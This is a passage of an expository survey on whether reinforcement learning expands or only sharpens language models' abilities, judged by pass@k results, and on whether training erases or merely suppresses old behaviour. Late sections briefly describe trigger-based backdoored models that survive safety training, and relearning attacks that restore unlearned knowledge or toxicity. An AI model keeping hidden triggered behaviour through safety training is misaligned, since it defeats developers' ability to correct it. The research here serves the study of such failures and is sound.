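| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
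| OVR 7B (text and images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. If training changed nothing, chance in sampling would still make some questions look gained and others lost, in roughly equal numbers. The excess of losses is larger than chance would easily produce for the first five models, but not for the last three. A split of 16 gains to 23 losses, for example, would not be unusual in 39 coin tosses.

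The ratio of losses to gains also depends on how many questions the starting model already solved. ProRL version 2's starting model solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions. After RL, the model no longer solved 175 of these (6.8%), but it solved 48 of the remaining 841 (5.7%). The unsolved questions are presumably harder, so gaining almost 6% of them matters more than the raw ratio of 3.6 losses per gain suggests.

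None of these eight models started from a purely pretrained model. Most began as distilled models, and OLMo-2 had been through preference training. The same researchers did start from a pretrained model, the math-focused Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when they compared DAPO with supervised training on the same dataset. With 256 answers per question on five benchmarks other than AIME 2024, DAPO gained 45 questions and lost 110, while supervised training gained 97 and lost 46. DAPO was often better with a single attempt. On Minerva, it led by 41% to 36% with one attempt but trailed by 55% to 67% with 256. The most likely reason for the difference is that the supervised model copied solutions it had not written, while the RL model had to find its own.

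The losses again grew with training when a distilled 1.5B model went through 300 steps of DAPO on olympiad problems. It had gained 13 questions and lost 22 at step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On two harder benchmarks, AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model was slightly ahead of its starting point midway through training and behind by the end.

Every model's final answers became more concentrated, but not every model's next-token predictions did. Average next-token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 for ProRL and from 0.18 to 0.29 for DAPO-32B. If training had only lowered the temperature, entropy should have fallen. The comparison is indirect, though, because each model's entropy was measured on its own text, and DAPO-32B's answers were more than three times as long as its starting model's.

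### What "absent" means

Because softmax never returns exactly zero, no experiment can show that an answer is missing from a model, only that it did not appear in k samples. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Even if the starting model fails all 8,192 attempts at a question, it may still solve it about 0.037% of the time, or once in 2,700 attempts.

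Raising k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, can reverse the conclusion about whether training added new abilities. One task in Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, asks for probabilities in dice games. ProRL solved every dice problem within 32 attempts. Its starting model solved none at the first attempt, 48% within 1,024 attempts, and all of them within 8,192. A test that stopped at 1,024 attempts would have suggested that only the trained model could solve more than half of the problems.

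Counting a problem as solved if any of 8,192 attempts succeeds can also understate what training changed, because a problem solved once counts the same as one solved every time. For a user who will draw at most ten answers, a rise from one success in 8,192 attempts to nearly certain success is in practice a new ability. On a hard version of a graph-colouring task, ProRL and its starting model both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts, but on the first attempt ProRL scored 96% and its starting model 12%.

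A small k can give a misleading impression for a different reason. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding and right after RL. They then drew 64 answers to each problem from the starting model:

| Samples | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

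The starting model already produced correct solutions to all 29 problems, and RL made those solutions more likely. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the starting model was right on almost one in four single attempts. A wrong greedy answer is only one failed attempt, so it is weak evidence that the model can't solve the problem. Testing the weak reading would require problems that the starting model fails hundreds or thousands of times.

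### When training continues

Du and colleagues also found that accuracy can keep rising after it seems to have levelled off. They traced the apparent plateau in their main RL run, which started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to a schedule that had reduced the learning rate almost to zero. When they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408 on a measure that ignores formatting.

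The reward also required the answer to appear inside a special tag or box, and by that measure accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.408. Most of this larger gain came from formatting, because the share of answers in a valid tag or box rose from 11% to 98%. The 0.300 figure appears to be the original model's score rather than the plateau's, since so few of the answers behind it were in a valid tag or box. In an earlier test, the model at the end of the short run scored 0.308, so most of the improvement probably came from the additional steps.

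The improvement is still uncertain. The confidence intervals in the earlier test imply about 120 test problems. If the later test used about as many, the gain is 13 problems, which is close to what chance could produce. The gain is also in single-answer accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the starting model could have solved those problems with more attempts.

Comparing RL with prompting helps separate what the starting model can do from what it does by default. In one of their tests, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the starting model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% that RL achieved without examples. On MATH-500, which is harder, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to only 45.2%, against 61.4% after RL. Most of the gain on GSM8K was therefore available without training, but much of the gain on MATH-500 was not, at least by this method.

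### How a rare answer becomes common

Yue and colleagues suggest a reason why RL might be unable to reach answers the starting model does not produce. The model learns only from answers it has written, pretraining determines which answers those are, and attempts that stray far from pretraining are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. This describes the first update well, but later updates use samples from the updated model, so the range of answers it learns from can change.

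In the earlier example of a solution with 20 forks, the needed token has probability 0.2 at each fork, so the average answer at first gets four right. If getting more forks right makes an answer somewhat more likely to pass the checker, then answers with five or six right, which are common, earn a little more reward than the rest, and training makes the needed tokens more probable. If one round of training raises the odds of the needed token by 41% at every fork, the average answer in the next round gets 5.2 right. After eight such rounds, the needed token has probability 0.8 and the average answer gets 16 right.

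The first round makes the complete solution about 200 times as probable, but it is still far too rare to turn up in practical sampling. By the eighth round, the model produces it about once in 87 attempts. Each update reinforces only answers that the current model has just produced. Yet a study that compared samples from the first and last models would report that the starting model never produced this solution.

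This route depends on partial success. If the checker accepts an answer only when all 20 choices are right, every sampled answer earns zero and the gradient vanishes. Real problems lie between these two cases. Many have easier solutions that share some steps with the rare one, and training on other prompts can also make those steps more probable through the shared weights. The weak reading therefore doesn't follow from the fact that policy gradients reinforce only what the model samples. How far training can change the model's answers depends on whether there is a series of partly successful answers that it can sample and reinforce in turn.

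### Prolonged training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tried to train long enough for such changes to accumulate. Their paper, *ProRL*, argues that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. They trained the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using GRPO with several additions intended to prevent early collapse, including a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced with the current policy.

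With these resets, the whole run can move much further from the original model, because the penalty only keeps each period close to its own reference. If training fully optimised the objective between resets, each period would apply the same reward tilting again, so m periods with weight β would have the same effect as a single period with weight β/m. For example, five periods at β = 0.5 would be equivalent to one at β = 0.1.

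*The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with *ProRL*, reports counts that make the case for expansion look weaker. Version 2 of the ProRL model solved 39 questions outside mathematics that its starting model did not, but only 9 such questions in mathematics. The starting model often lost points on Reasoning Gym because it wrote correct answers in the wrong form, such as a fraction in a different notation or digits without spaces. The ProRL model had learned the expected form from training on these puzzles. *The Invisible Leash* therefore clarified the instructions and accepted more answer formats before counting, so its scores are not comparable with those in the *ProRL* paper.

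Some gains remained after this correction. On boxnet, a planning task with structured answers, the starting model solved 34.5% of the problems within 16,384 attempts and ProRL solved 49.2%. On another graph-colouring task, the starting model solved 0% at the first attempt and ProRL solved 88%, but the starting model reached 90% within 4,096 attempts. On some tasks, the starting model clearly overtook ProRL when both had more attempts. On leg_counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a group of animals, ProRL led by 28% to 4% at the first attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% at 1,024. A long training run can therefore increase the share of problems a model is able to solve on some tasks while reducing it on others.

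### Combining skills

The researchers suggest that gains on tasks like boxnet arise because the starting model can do each part but rarely gets all the parts right together. Suppose a model performs each operation correctly with probability 0.3. It then solves a two-operation problem 9% of the time, and a group of 16 answers has a 78% chance of containing at least one success for RL to reinforce. It solves an eight-operation problem less than once in 15,000 attempts, and has only about a 6.5% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 samples.

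If RL on the two-operation problems raises the reliability of each operation to 0.9, the model will solve 43% of the eight-operation problems, although it never saw a correct solution to one during training. By the usual sampling test, this would count as an expansion.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a language model a set of invented functions that transform strings of letters, so they knew exactly which skills it had before RL. They then used RL to train it on problems that nested one function inside another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen in training, including some nested more deeply than any training problem. In control experiments, RL on single functions did not produce this ability. Supervised training on nested problems did not produce it either, which suggests that the gain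 depended on more than exposure to such problems. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model had already learned that task's basic operations.

This is the clearest evidence against the weak reading, because the design excludes most of the usual explanations. Pretraining data could not have contained the invented functions, and a long transformed string is hard to guess. But the task was artificial, and its conditions favoured RL. The skills were separate and reliable, the training problems were easy enough to give some reward from the start, and deeper problems needed only more of the same operation. Mathematics rarely divides into such separate skills, and the counts above suggest that ordinary RLVR on mathematics seldom produces a comparable effect.

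### Giving more weight to rare successes

If RL loses rare solutions because it hardly reinforces them, changing the objective should help. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the difference between two objectives. Ordinary RL maximises the average of p, the probability of solving each problem. Maximum likelihood, the standard objective in supervised learning, maximises the average of log p. Its gradient is

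∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p

so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets 100 times as much weight as it would in ordinary RL. The logarithm also has a direct connection with pass@k. Expanding it in powers of the failure probability gives

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

and (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Maximising log p therefore improves pass@k for every k at once, with a weight of 1/k on each. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term, pass@1.

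Computing the full sum would require an unlimited number of samples, so the method, called MaxRL, approximates it by dividing each answer's advantage by the share of correct answers in the group. Drawing more answers provably brings the expected update closer to the maximum-likelihood gradient, whereas in ordinary RL it only reduces the noise. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the mean-centred advantages in a group of 16 answers.

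| Correct answers in the group | RLOO-style RL | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.1 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives as much extra weight to problems the model almost always solves as to problems it almost never solves. Researchers conjecture that this weighting contributes to the drop in pass@k when a training set contains many easy problems.

The experiment used two purely pretrained models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Each was trained with MaxRL and, separately, with GRPO for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. Across the two models and four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@k was higher than the starting model's in seven of eight cases, while GRPO's fell behind at large k. MaxRL also matched or beat GRPO with a single attempt. The objection that correct answers may be lucky guesses is weaker here, because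 lucky guesses usually help the starting model and would make it harder to overtake.

In one test, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, trained on the same GSM8K problems up to 50 times. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-answer accuracy after about ten passes, but their pass@k fell substantially. MaxRL learned more slowly, overtook them at around 30 passes and kept its pass@k above the starting model's for much of the run. So at least part of the shrinkage that Yue and colleagues observed comes from the choice of objective and is not a necessary result of learning from sampled answers.

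Like GRPO, MaxRL gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is wrong. It also treats all correct answers in a group alike, so while it keeps training from neglecting difficult problems, it does not favor an unusual solution to a problem that the model already solves another way.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) address that second limit in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. They found that GRPO tends to reinforce correct solutions that are already probable and neglect rare ones, so they added a bonus for correct solutions that have low probability under the model. They tested this on formal theorem proving, where a program checks every step of a proof, so a lucky final answer is impossible. The bonus improved the chance of finding a proof over a wide range of sample sizes. Extra updates on each batch of samples also helped, which again suggests that ordinary settings of the algorithm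 cause some of the sharpening.

### Models without a public starting point

All these comparisons need the starting model as well as the trained one. The companies that build the most capable models generally don't release the pre-RL version, and they rarely describe the training in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Outsiders therefore can't use pass@k to find out whether RL is responsible for results such as those Epoch AI reported on in September 2026, which involved unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A solution to an open problem was presumably not in the training data in finished form, but it could still have come from pretraining, supervised training on expert solutions, RL or a very large number of attempts. To separate these, a company would have to sample its own starting model on the same problems with the same budget and tools.

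## Whether training removes old behaviour

If RL can make rare answers common, it might also remove common ones. Developers rely on this when they train a model to stop insulting users or giving dangerous instructions. Whether they succeed depends on whether unlearning means local suppression, general suppression or erasure. Local suppression makes the behaviour rare on the training prompts, while general suppression makes it rare on all prompts. Erasure means that neither prompting nor brief retraining can bring it back.

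A suppressed behaviour can still be a mode, because the KL-penalised optimum keeps equally unwanted neighbours in the same order of probability, however rare they become. An insult can also stop being a mode just because a rewording of it becomes more probable.

### Where a penalty sends the probability

Suppose a model has four possible outputs, a to d, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. It writes one of them and receives an advantage of −1. With a learning rate of 1, the policy gradient lowers the logit of the penalised output by one minus its probability, and raises every other logit by that output's own probability. The result depends on which output the model happened to write:

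| Output | Before | After penalising d | After penalising a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| c | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| d | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Penalising output a flattens the distribution, while penalising d sharpens it. When d is penalised, its probability falls by less than 0.01, but the probability of a rises by 0.10. Most of that increase comes from b and c, which were not penalised.

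Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain a problem with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Running DPO for too long on a fixed set of pairs makes even the preferred answers less likely. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), penalties become harmful once a rejected answer is already very unlikely. The paper reproduces the effect in logistic regression, so it isn't specific to language models.

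Sampling from the current model partly protects RL from this squeezing. In the example, the model writes output a 70 times as often as output d, so penalties on a can offset the squeezing caused by penalties on d. If all four outputs were wrong and earned the same penalty, the average update would be zero. DPO on a fixed dataset lacks this balance because it keeps penalising the same rejected answers, however rare they have become.

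Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing nevertheless limits exploration in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 3,000 to 10,000 problems and found that pass@128 on AIME 2025 did not rise steadily with training. Squeezing could cause this, but so could sampling noise or the ordinary drift between equally good answers, and pass@128 doesn't measure which answers gained or lost probability. To counter squeezing, they alternate RL with phases in which the model imitates a selection of its own answers, favouring unlikely ones. On BRUMO, an olympiad-level benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained this way reached a pass@128 of 63.3%, 10 points higher than with GRPO.

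Penalising the most common form of a behaviour may not remove it. Suppose a and b are two wordings of the same insult. Three penalties on a reduce its probability from 0.70 to 0.24, but b rises from 0.20 to 0.59 and becomes the most probable output. The total probability of the insult falls only from 0.90 to 0.83. Continued RL would start to penalise b as the model wrote it more often, so the developer has to keep training until no common variant is left.

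### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested penalties separately from rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with eight answers per problem. One version learned only from correct answers, and another learned only from wrong ones. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent. AMC23 is another set of American competition problems.

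| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2, 96.9 | 6.1, 46.7 | 41.0, 100 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1, 91.2 | 11.6, 43.3 | 62.6, 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7, 96.9 | 10.0, 53.3 | 60.9, 100 |
| GRPO | 76.3, 95.5 | 10.3, 50.0 | 61.7, 97.5 |

Penalising wrong answers alone produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in single-answer accuracy and preserved pass@256. Training on correct answers alone achieved similar accuracy, but the model could no longer solve some problems that the starting model could solve with many attempts. The differences on AIME amount to only two or three problems, but the pattern on MATH is much less likely to be due to chance.

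In theory, the two versions should behave identically, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one. Increasing the first is therefore the same objective as decreasing the second, with the same exact gradient. The difference must come from practical details such as sampling and step size. Suppose a model gives two correct answers a probability of 0.5 each, and eight sampled answers contain five of one and three of the other. Training only on correct answers would favour the one that appeared five times, although neither is better, while training only on wrong answers would change nothing because there are none in the sample. Over many updates, such chance imbalances could concentrate the model on a few solutions. This fits a result from Fan and colleagues, whose small classifier collapsed fastest when trained on rewards without subtracting the mean.

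Zhu and colleagues explain their result by concluding that penalties move probability towards alternatives that are already likely under the model. On average, penalising a wrong token e raises the logit of another token k in proportion to π_e × π_k. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same formula but concludes that penalties speed up collapse, because the most likely alternative gains most. Both descriptions are partly right in the four-output example, where penalising output a increases the ratio of b to c from 2.2 to 2.5 but makes the distribution as a whole more even. Collapse is the better description when the penalised token is rare and a single alternative dominates.

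Neither account involves new behaviour. At any one position, penalising a token raises the probability of the others and keeps them in the order the model already ranked them. A penalty can therefore remove the leading mode and make the second-ranked one the most likely.

### Behaviour that never appears in training

A policy gradient can only penalise what the model writes during training. A run with 1,000 steps, 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt produces about a million answers. If an unwanted behaviour has a probability of one in ten million on those prompts, it has about a 10% chance of appearing during the run. The same behaviour might be common on other prompts, such as those in a different language, and still receive no direct penalty if the training set contains no such prompts.

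In experiments from around 2024, researchers trained models to behave in a particular way when the prompt contained a trigger. Later safety training, including RL, often failed to remove the behaviour when the trigger was present. Researchers had usually used supervised training to instil the behaviour shortly beforehand, so the results are weak evidence about behaviour learned in pretraining.

Training can still change a behaviour that is never sampled, because different behaviours share weights. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model on questions with one label, and this changed its answers to questions with the other label. The two sets of prompts were almost identical, though, and a behaviour on very different prompts would probably change less.

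Such indirect effects can also damage behaviour that the developer wants to keep. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalties in GRPO can leave correct answers barely more likely than before, or even less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that this gets worse when the wrong answers are already improbable or when the network represents them much like correct ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO and proposes a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update. A developer could use such a score to skip penalties that would mostly hurt good answers, but the behaviour attached to those tokens would then go unpenalised.

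### Why RL disturbs other abilities less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under RL and under supervised fine-tuning. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, which let them compare the two methods at the same accuracy on the new task. RL left the language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most of all for the models trained on mathematics.

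Forgetting was closely related to KL(π₀‖π), the distance between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π on the new task's prompts. In a small image classifier, a quadratic function of this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for the best measure of weight change. For the language models, the KL distance explained 71%.

The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the researchers could calculate which correct labelling was closest to the starting model. Supervised training on that labelling caused even less forgetting than RL. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the model learns to output than on the algorithm that teaches it.

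The paper also includes a theorem that policy gradients with a right-or-wrong reward converge to the correct policy closest to the starting model. The argument treats training as alternating between two exact steps, keeping only the correct answers and refitting the policy to them. Ordinary policy gradients on a softmax policy do not follow this path, because they widen the probability gap between equally good answers, but they may still end up fairly close to the starting model. In the earlier example, where the correct answers C1 and C2 start at probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, the closest correct policy has a KL distance KL(π‖π₀) of 1.05. A policy that always answers C1 has a distance of 1.20. A policy that always answers C2, which supervised training on another author's solutions could easily require, has a distance of 3.00.

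*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for RL with instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. Each cell gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on the trained task, then the average change on other tasks.

| Model and training | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | +25.2, −27.8 | +11.1, −38.5 | +25.5, −36.4 |
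| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | +18.4, −3.4 | +14.6, +0.2 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | +24.2, −5.6 | +9.4, −14.6 | +10.4, −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | +17.0, −0.2 | +8.4, −0.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

Their results support the KL explanation less strongly. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL distance and forgetting was only 0.52. GRPO training on arithmetic moved a small Llama model by a KL distance of 70.6 without reducing its average accuracy on other tasks. Supervised training on general knowledge moved a small Qwen model by only 3.0, but its accuracy on other tasks fell by 14 points. KL distances evidently can't be compared across tasks.

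Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. both attribute RL's lower forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers the current model has just written. Shenfeld et al. removed the penalties for wrong answers from RL and still saw little forgetting, while a method that learned from fixed right and wrong answers forgot about as much as supervised training. Chen et al. removed the KL penalty and, in a separate test, the advantage estimate, and RL still forgot little in most cases. Supervised training on answers the model rewrote at the start of each pass also caused little or no forgetting.

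However, supervised training on correct answers that the starting model generated once, before training, caused heavy forgetting. This seems to conflict with the KL explanation, because those answers are samples from the correct policy closest to the starting model, but the trained models did not stay close to the starting model. On general knowledge, a small Llama model moved by 39.3 with this method and by 4.1 with GRPO. Evidently, a nearby target is not enough to prevent forgetting if training overshoots it, and fresh samples may help by correcting the overshoot.

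### The two-mode illustration

Chen and colleagues also illustrate why RL forgets less than supervised training by representing a model as a curve with two humps, an old one for existing knowledge and a new one for the task. To match the target, the old hump must move from −3.5 to −3.0 and the new one from 0.5 to 3.5. Supervised training corresponds to minimising the forward KL divergence, which averages over samples from the target. RL corresponds to minimising the reverse KL divergence, which averages over samples from the model.

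Supervised training first stretches the new hump towards its target, then takes probability from the old one. By the time the model has mostly learned the new task, the overlap with the old target has fallen by 0.12. RL moves the new hump to its target and leaves the old one largely intact. If the model starts with only one hump, RL instead loses slightly more of the old knowledge than supervised training, 0.70 against 0.64. RL also starts to cause forgetting in the two-hump case when the new target is further away.

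In this picture, RL preserves one mode while moving another to a point where the starting density was about 10,000 times lower than at the old peak. This supports the claim that old behaviour survives, but not the claim that RL leaves all local optima in place. The comparison with language is also loose, because a peak on a line can move smoothly to a new position, while there may be no sensible text halfway between two of a model's answers.

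### What less forgetting means for removal

The property that protects useful abilities can also protect unwanted ones. If a behaviour makes up 5% of the answers on the training prompts, the closest policy without it has a KL distance KL(π‖π₀) of only 0.05. A model can therefore stop the behaviour on those prompts with little other change. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets in the benchmarks they used to measure forgetting, so RL on an unrelated task seems to preserve much of a model's safety behaviour. We should expect it to preserve unsafe tendencies too, unless the training prompts bring them out.

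Supervised training disturbs old behaviour more than reinforcement learning does, but it doesn't reliably erase it. After supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 on a conversation benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero. A short run on puzzles probably didn't destroy the model's ability to converse. Chen and colleagues cite Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, who suggest that a fine-tuned model often applies the wrong skill to a prompt, and that a well-chosen prompt can recover the right one.

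### What the weights can and cannot show

Researchers have also looked for surviving behaviour in the network's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that RL changes only a small part of the network, even when training can update all of it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, checked this on publicly released models and found that 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised training.

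Much of this sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps only two to three significant digits, so a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight can be lost to rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

*The Path Not Taken* argues that rounding is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes fall in similar places across runs. It compared five RL runs that began from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer it examined, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. RL also tended to avoid changing the principal directions, along which a weight matrix amplifies its inputs most, while supervised training changed them more.

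Old behaviour may not survive RL even if most of the pretrained weights are unchanged, because small changes in weights can have large effects on behaviour when they all push the same way. Suppose a token's logit is the sum of 4,000 terms, one per weight, each of size 0.1. If training changes a quarter of the weights by 0.4%, each in the direction that lowers the logit, and leaves the rest unchanged, the logit falls by 0.4. That is enough to turn a 55% to 45% preference over another token into 45% to 55%, which changes the top-1 token.

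Shenfeld and colleagues saw forgetting after small weight changes and none after some large ones. Measuring weight changes can help explain how RL and supervised training differ, but only testing the model's outputs can show whether it still has an old behaviour.

### Whether suppressed behaviour comes back

Most tests of erasure come from research on unlearning, where developers try to remove dangerous knowledge or private data, usually without RL. A common test is a relearning attack, in which the tester briefly retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour returns. If it does, the retraining may have taught the behaviour again rather than recovered it. To avoid this problem, testers can remove a set of facts, retrain the model on half of them and test it on the other half. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work by Deeb and Roger in which leading methods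 failed this kind of test, with recovery rates above 88%.

Penalty-based methods are the most relevant to RL. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined negative preference optimisation (NPO), which only lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten. Retraining on a random subset of the forgotten data reversed the unlearning in just over 100 steps.

The tabular model may explain why making a behaviour unlikely does so little to prevent its return. Under supervised training on examples of the behaviour, an output that starts with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 4 time units to reach one half, and an output that starts at one in a million takes about 7.4. Reducing the probability by a further factor of a thousand therefore less than doubles the time needed to restore the behaviour.

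*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes research that found unlearning methods no more robust than safety fine-tuning, since both mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. One possible cause, according to the survey, is that the unlearning method NPO leaves the weights at a sharp minimum of the training loss, where small changes are enough to undo the unlearning. Training that seeks a flatter minimum reportedly makes the unlearning harder to reverse. But *Dual-Space Smoothness* reports "catastrophic collapse" when a model trained this way was retrained. A model that collapses during retraining does in a sense resist recovery, but the collapse doesn't show that the knowledge had been removed.

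A model that no longer shows a behaviour when tested with prompts may still show it again after retraining. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to recover toxic behaviour by retraining, by altering the network's internal activations and by an automated search for prompts. Some of its retraining data has little connection with the removed behaviour, so if toxicity returns after training on that data, the data is unlikely to have taught it. *RepSelect* (2026), which restricts unlearning to selected parts of the network's representations, found that examples in the prompt barely recovered the knowledge it had removed. When the aim was to remove a tendency, other methods looked about as good as RepSelect at first but had almost no resistance to retraining.

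RL itself can also bring out an ability that a model already shows under a different prompt format. Qwen3-4B, which is already post-trained, can answer with or without an extended reasoning stage. With it, the model scores 94.5% on MATH. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model without that stage and penalised only wrong answers, its accuracy rose to 94.0%. Training on correct answers alone brought no improvement.

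Few experiments use RL itself to remove old behaviour. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) used GRPO to make models stop recalling a well-known algorithm. A judge model rewarded answers that were readable and did not reveal the algorithm, and a separate term in the objective protected other knowledge. The researchers then asked the models to recover the algorithm with different levels of hints. A preparatory stage came before GRPO, so RL may not be responsible for all of the suppression.

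This reward encourages the model not to mention the algorithm, which it can do without forgetting it. If the model produces the algorithm after a hint, it may have worked it out again or remembered it. The study is about invention, so it depends on the model having worked the algorithm out again, while a test of erasure has to rule out the possibility that the model remembered it.

Invented knowledge would make it easier to tell whether RL erases what a model knows or only suppresses it. Researchers could teach a model made-up string functions, as Yuan and colleagues did, and then use RL to suppress its answers about all of them. After that, they would retrain it on half of the functions and test it on the rest, which it could not work out from the retraining data. A second model, which had never learned the functions, would get the same retraining and test. If only the first model could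 use the functions left out of retraining, RL had suppressed its knowledge of them without erasing it.
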